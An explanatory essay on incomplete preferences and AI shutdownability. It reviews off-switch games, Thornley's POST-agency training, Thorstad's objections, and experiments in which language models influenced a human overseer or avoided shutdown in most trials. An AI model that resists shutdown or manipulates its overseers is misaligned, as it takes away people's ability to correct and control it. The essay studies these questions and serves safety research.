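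There are also reasons not to build agents that can change their objectives. They might adopt objectives we don't want, and they would be harder to interpret. We may also want to reserve certain trade-offs for people. Wang doesn't reach a verdict on whether to build them. A less ambitious agent could keep its objectives and, for example, choose whichever option better fits a plan it has already begun. Ana can do this without coming to prefer X to Y.

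### Learning from people who had to choose

AI companies often train language models on people's comparisons. The model produces two answers, a person says which is better, and the company uses many such judgements to train a second model, the reward model, to predict what people will prefer. The person usually has to pick one answer. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) argues that this forced choice misrepresents people who can't compare the answers.

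Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues devised a game in which a robot tries to give a person what she wants but has to learn what that is from her choices. The robot can carry out its plan, do nothing, or ask her. If it asks, she either approves the plan or switches the robot off. If she never makes mistakes and asking takes no time or effort, the robot does at least as well by asking as by choosing either of the other options.

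If the person sometimes makes mistakes, whether the robot asks her before acting depends on how uncertain it is about what she wants. Suppose she decides wrongly one time in ten. A robot that is certain its plan is worth 10 to her, and that doing nothing is worth 0, expects 10 from acting and 9 from asking, so it acts. If it instead thinks there is a 30% chance that the plan is worth −10, it expects 4 from acting and 6 from asking, so it asks. Benavoli and colleagues prove that a robot with no uncertainty about what a person wants never does best by asking someone who makes mistakes. In 1,000 simulated games, a robot that relied on a single best estimate never asked.

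They then consider a rational person who has two utility functions and no settled way to combine them. Each time she chooses, she weighs one function against the other, but the weight varies a little. In Ana's case, X beats Y by 14 points on the book score and loses by 5 on the father score. If she gives the book score a weight of *w* and the father score 1 − *w*, she picks X when 14*w* is more than 5(1 − *w*), which is when *w* is above about 0.26. If *w* varies around that figure, she will pick X on some days and Y on others. She will always pick X+ over X, because it is higher on both scores.

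A system that assumes a person has a single utility function will treat reversals in her choices as mistakes, even if she is rational. If a robot is also certain about what she wants, it will have no reason to ask her. Benavoli and colleagues conclude that people should be able to say they can't compare two options, and that systems should learn several utility functions from their answers. In a small demonstration, they recovered the shapes of two hidden utility functions from 100 choices in which the chooser could keep more than one option.

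Benavoli and colleagues call the current procedure for aligning AI "flawed from the start", but their proof supports a narrower conclusion. Forced choices are certain to make the robot avoid supervision only if it has no uncertainty about what the person wants. An uncertain robot asks only when it expects asking to turn out at least as well as acting or doing nothing, so a slightly uncertain one may still not ask. Letting options be incomparable doesn't guarantee that the robot will ask, either. They prove that asking a rational person is never worse than the alternatives, but if she can't compare the robot's plan with doing nothing, the rule of maximality would also let the robot go ahead without her. They avoid this by saying that the robot takes no action when its options are incomparable.

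Forced choices lose information. If Ana picked X over Y in six out of ten comparisons, she might slightly prefer X but often choose Y by mistake, or she might have no preference. Wang adds that people sometimes form a preference only by deliberating about the choice, and a record of their choices doesn't show that either.

### Putting shutdown first

An agent that cares about finishing a task has a reason to resist shutdown, because it can't finish the task once it is off. Benavoli and colleagues want an agent that never blocks a shutdown that a person has ordered and never causes one that she hasn't. They also assume that her preferences about shutdown and about the task are independent of each other. They prove that the agent's utility must then be the value of what it does for her plus the value of its being on or off. The second value must depend on her order, so the agent in effect gets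 extra utility for obeying.

No finite bonus for obeying is always big enough. If obeying is worth 100 and each unfinished task is worth 30, the agent will shut down with three tasks left but not with four. With a bigger bonus, it just takes more tasks to outweigh it. An infinite bonus doesn't work either, because infinity plus a good result is no larger than infinity plus a poor one, so the agent couldn't tell which tasks to do. Benavoli and colleagues therefore give each option two numbers, as Martin Smith did for deaths and headaches. The agent compares options by obedience first, and by task value only when they are equally obedient.

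They acknowledge that lexical priority is hard to apply when almost any action carries a small risk of breaking the top rule. But they think a shutdown order is easier to handle because its meaning is fairly clear and engineers can prepare for its effects, for instance by making sure a pilot can take over from an autopilot. This is plausible once the order has arrived. Before then, the agent can only make its future obedience more or less likely. If any increase in that likelihood outranked its task, the agent might spend all its time checking its off switch. The priority therefore needs a limit, such as applying only to orders the agent has already received.

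Benavoli and colleagues suggest a similar order for language models, in which the system prompt (standing instructions, usually from the developer or the business using the model) has strict priority over what the user types. Developers typically intend the system prompt to take precedence. But Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues found in 2025 that, for most models, an instruction to allow shutdown worked less well in the system prompt than in the user's message. So stating an order of priority doesn't ensure a model will follow it.

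### Gaps on purpose

Another approach is to deliberately give agents preference gaps. Several theorems show that agents often have an incentive to prevent or cause their own shutdown, but Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards Shutdownable Agents* that these theorems all assume complete preferences. Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, proposes training agents that have preferences only between histories in which shutdown comes at the same time. If shutdown came on Tuesday either way, an agent that wants paperclips would prefer making five before then to making four. But it would have no preference between any history with shutdown on Tuesday and any with shutdown on Wednesday, however many paperclips it made in each.

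Thornley argues that having no preference between shutdown times wouldn't lead an agent to resist shutdown half the time. Thornley's reason is that a competent agent is never certain when it will be shut down, so each of its options carries some chance of every possible time. Whether it resists depends on whether it will give anything up to change those chances. If a wheel decides which free ice cream you get, and you don't prefer any flavour to another, you won't pay the seller a dollar to tilt the wheel towards vanilla. Thornley argues that the agent likewise won't give anything up to change the chances of each shutdown time.

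In Thornley's example, resisting shutdown takes effort that would otherwise have produced one paperclip:

| | Chance of early shutdown | Paperclips if early | Paperclips if late | Expected paperclips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | 90% | 1 | 3 | 1.2 |
| Resist shutdown | 10% | 0 | 2 | 1.8 |

An agent that maximises expected paperclips will resist shutdown. Thornley's agent compares resisting with allowing shutdown separately for each shutdown time. Allowing it yields one more paperclip whether shutdown comes early or late, so the agent allows it. Resistance nearly always uses some time or energy that the agent could have spent on its goals, so Thornley expects this result to hold in almost every situation.

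This comparison doesn't settle cases where one option is better if shutdown is early and the other is better if it is late. Say the agent can earn its user $1 today, or nothing today and $3 tomorrow if it is still running. Thornley's further conditions imply that the agent adds up the utilities for each shutdown time and ignores how likely each time is. Earning $1 today scores 1 + 1, because the user gets $1 whether shutdown is early or late. Waiting scores 0 + 3, so the agent waits. It plans for the future but acts as if it were certain that it can't affect when it is shut down.

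The agent therefore ends up with complete preferences over all the options it will face. Its gaps are between options that don't allow all the same shutdown times, and it meets those only in training. Thornley uses the gaps to train the agent to have an unusual complete ranking that violates the independence axiom, not to build an agent that gets stuck as Ana does. Thornley considers whether the threat of money pumps might lead the agent to change its preferences, and answers that this would probably be difficult, take a lot of resources, and be easy for people to notice.

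### Training the gaps

*Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (Thornley, Roman and colleagues, 2024) introduced a reward designed to produce these gaps. The agent collects coins in a small grid and can press a button that delays its shutdown. It plays the same grid many times, and it earns less for a coin the more often it has already chosen the same length of game. The reward is multiplied by λ^(*a* − (*i* − 1)/*k*), where λ is between 0 and 1, *a* is how often the agent has already chosen that length, *i* is the round number and *k* is the number of lengths available. With λ at 0.9 and two lengths, an agent that played two short games would have its third-round reward multiplied by 0.9 for another short game and by about 1.11 for a long one. Because the agent can't remember earlier rounds, its best policy is to choose each length half the time and collect the most valuable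 coins it can in either case.

The 2024 study trained simple agents on a single grid. Cullen and colleagues trained neural networks with two standard algorithms, PPO and A2C, and tested them on 200 grids the networks hadn't seen. They also trained a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, and tested it on 1,000 written descriptions of similar choices. In the table, usefulness is the average share of the available coin value that the agent collected, given the length it chose. Neutrality is 0 if the agent always chose the same length in a given grid and 1 if it chose two lengths equally often.

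| | Usefulness, ordinary reward | Usefulness, new reward | Neutrality, ordinary reward | Neutrality, new reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.667 | 0.742 | 0 | 0.747 |
| A2C | 0.635 | 0.742 | 0 | 0.769 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0 | 0.966 |

The training worked on unfamiliar grids, and the neural networks became more useful. Cullen and colleagues suspect that acting partly at random stopped the networks from fitting the training grids too closely.

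A further test, closer to the behaviour that matters, gave the language model 100 written scenarios in which it could influence a human overseer. Doing so brought a higher expected reward but reduced oversight. Leaving the overseer alone kept the oversight and did better for any given shutdown time. With ordinary training, the model chose to influence the overseer 91% of the time, and with the new training it did so 47% of the time. That is a large drop, but Thornley's theory predicts that the agent will *never* choose an option that is worse for every shutdown time. The 47% rate looks close to chance, as if the model had learned to choose randomly between the options instead of comparing them separately for each shutdown time. Cullen and colleagues plan to test for that comparison directly.

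### What the agent gives up

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that the training makes agents worse at their jobs. If pressing the button gave an agent time to collect a thousand extra coins, a neutral agent would still press it only half the time. The agent would still get a full score for usefulness, because the measure counts only the coins available in the time it chose. Thorstad compares the agent to someone who argues that they should evade their taxes because they will be richer if they don't pay, whether or not they go to jail. That argument ignores that not paying makes jail more likely.

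Thornley discusses a similar case and replies that this reasoning is a mistake only for people who would rather stay out of jail. The agent doesn't prefer longer histories to shorter ones, so it isn't failing by its own standards. That is a good defence of the agent's consistency, but its user may well want it to keep running. In one of Thornley's examples, an agent can earn its user $1 legally or steal $2. If it works legally, it will almost certainly keep running and earn another $100, but if it steals, people will almost certainly shut it down before it can earn that $100. Working has an expected value of $100 and stealing about $3, but a neutral agent steals because stealing brings in $1 more for either shutdown time.

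Thornley answers that people can shut the agent down and retrain it to dislike stealing, and can repeat this for every other bad choice they discover. This is reasonable if the alternative is an agent that won't let anyone correct it. It works less well for harm that people can't undo, since they would discover the problem only after the agent had acted.

Thornley also admits exceptions to the claim that the agent won't resist shutdown. For example, the agent might build a robot that will resist shutdown on its behalf if the agent later gets good news. Thornley expects such arrangements to be rare because they use resources.

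Thorstad also doubts that the problem is as serious as Thornley's earlier theorem suggests. The theorem assumes that an agent cares whether it has tampered with its shutdown button only because of the consequences. Thorstad's dog wants to eat something disgusting on a walk, but drops it when told to, because it prefers obeying a command to eating. An agent that cared about people's wishes might likewise prefer to shut down once asked. It might also take the request as evidence that carrying on would be dangerous. But Thornley's proposal is meant as a backstop for agents that have learned the wrong goals and may not care what people want, so the disagreement is partly about how likely such agents are.

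Both Thorstad and those on Thornley's side cite a study in which Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 language models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next one would shut them down. The three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, avoided shutdown in 88% to 95% of trials. Telling them to allow shutdown cut the rate to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind later eliminated the resistance in three leading models by explaining how to comply, which suggests that unclear instructions were a large part of the problem. The studies tested 2025 models on a harmless task, so they are weak evidence either way about more capable agents with more at stake.

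### Whether choices can reveal a gap

Some researchers study the preferences of language models by giving them pairs of options and recording what they choose. Wang points out that the studies modelled on economics assume the model either prefers one option or is indifferent, so they could never find a gap, where the model does neither. Studies of moral dilemmas look for conflicts between principles instead, but principles can conflict even when the options tie. Wang concludes that researchers can't tell a gap from a tie or from uncertainty by looking at choices alone. Wang also doubts that a language model recommending a holiday destination is choosing at all, since it is predicting text and won't take the holiday itself.

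That conclusion is too strong for ties. Researchers could run the small improvement test on a model by offering it the same pairs many times. If it always chose X+ over X, but split evenly between X and Y and between X+ and Y, then X and Y couldn't be tied, even if the model sometimes slipped at random. If they were tied, X+ would be better than Y by the same amount as it is better than X, so slips frequent enough to hide the extra hour when the model compared X+ with Y should also hide it when the model compared X+ with X.

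The language model that Cullen and colleagues trained shows part of this pattern. It chose the longer game 436 times out of 1,000 and the shorter one 564 times, although the coin in the longer game was worth 1 to 25 more. The model seems to have a gap by Thornley's definition, which uses the same test.

Forced choices tell researchers much less about why a pattern like this occurs. Raleigh's agent, whose preferences are complete but not transitive, could split its choices the same way. So could an agent that always has a complete ranking but weighs its objectives slightly differently each time. Researchers could add "I can't compare these" as an answer, but Wang doubts that most people could reliably distinguish that from being unsure or indifferent, and a model that learned from their answers would probably repeat their confusion.
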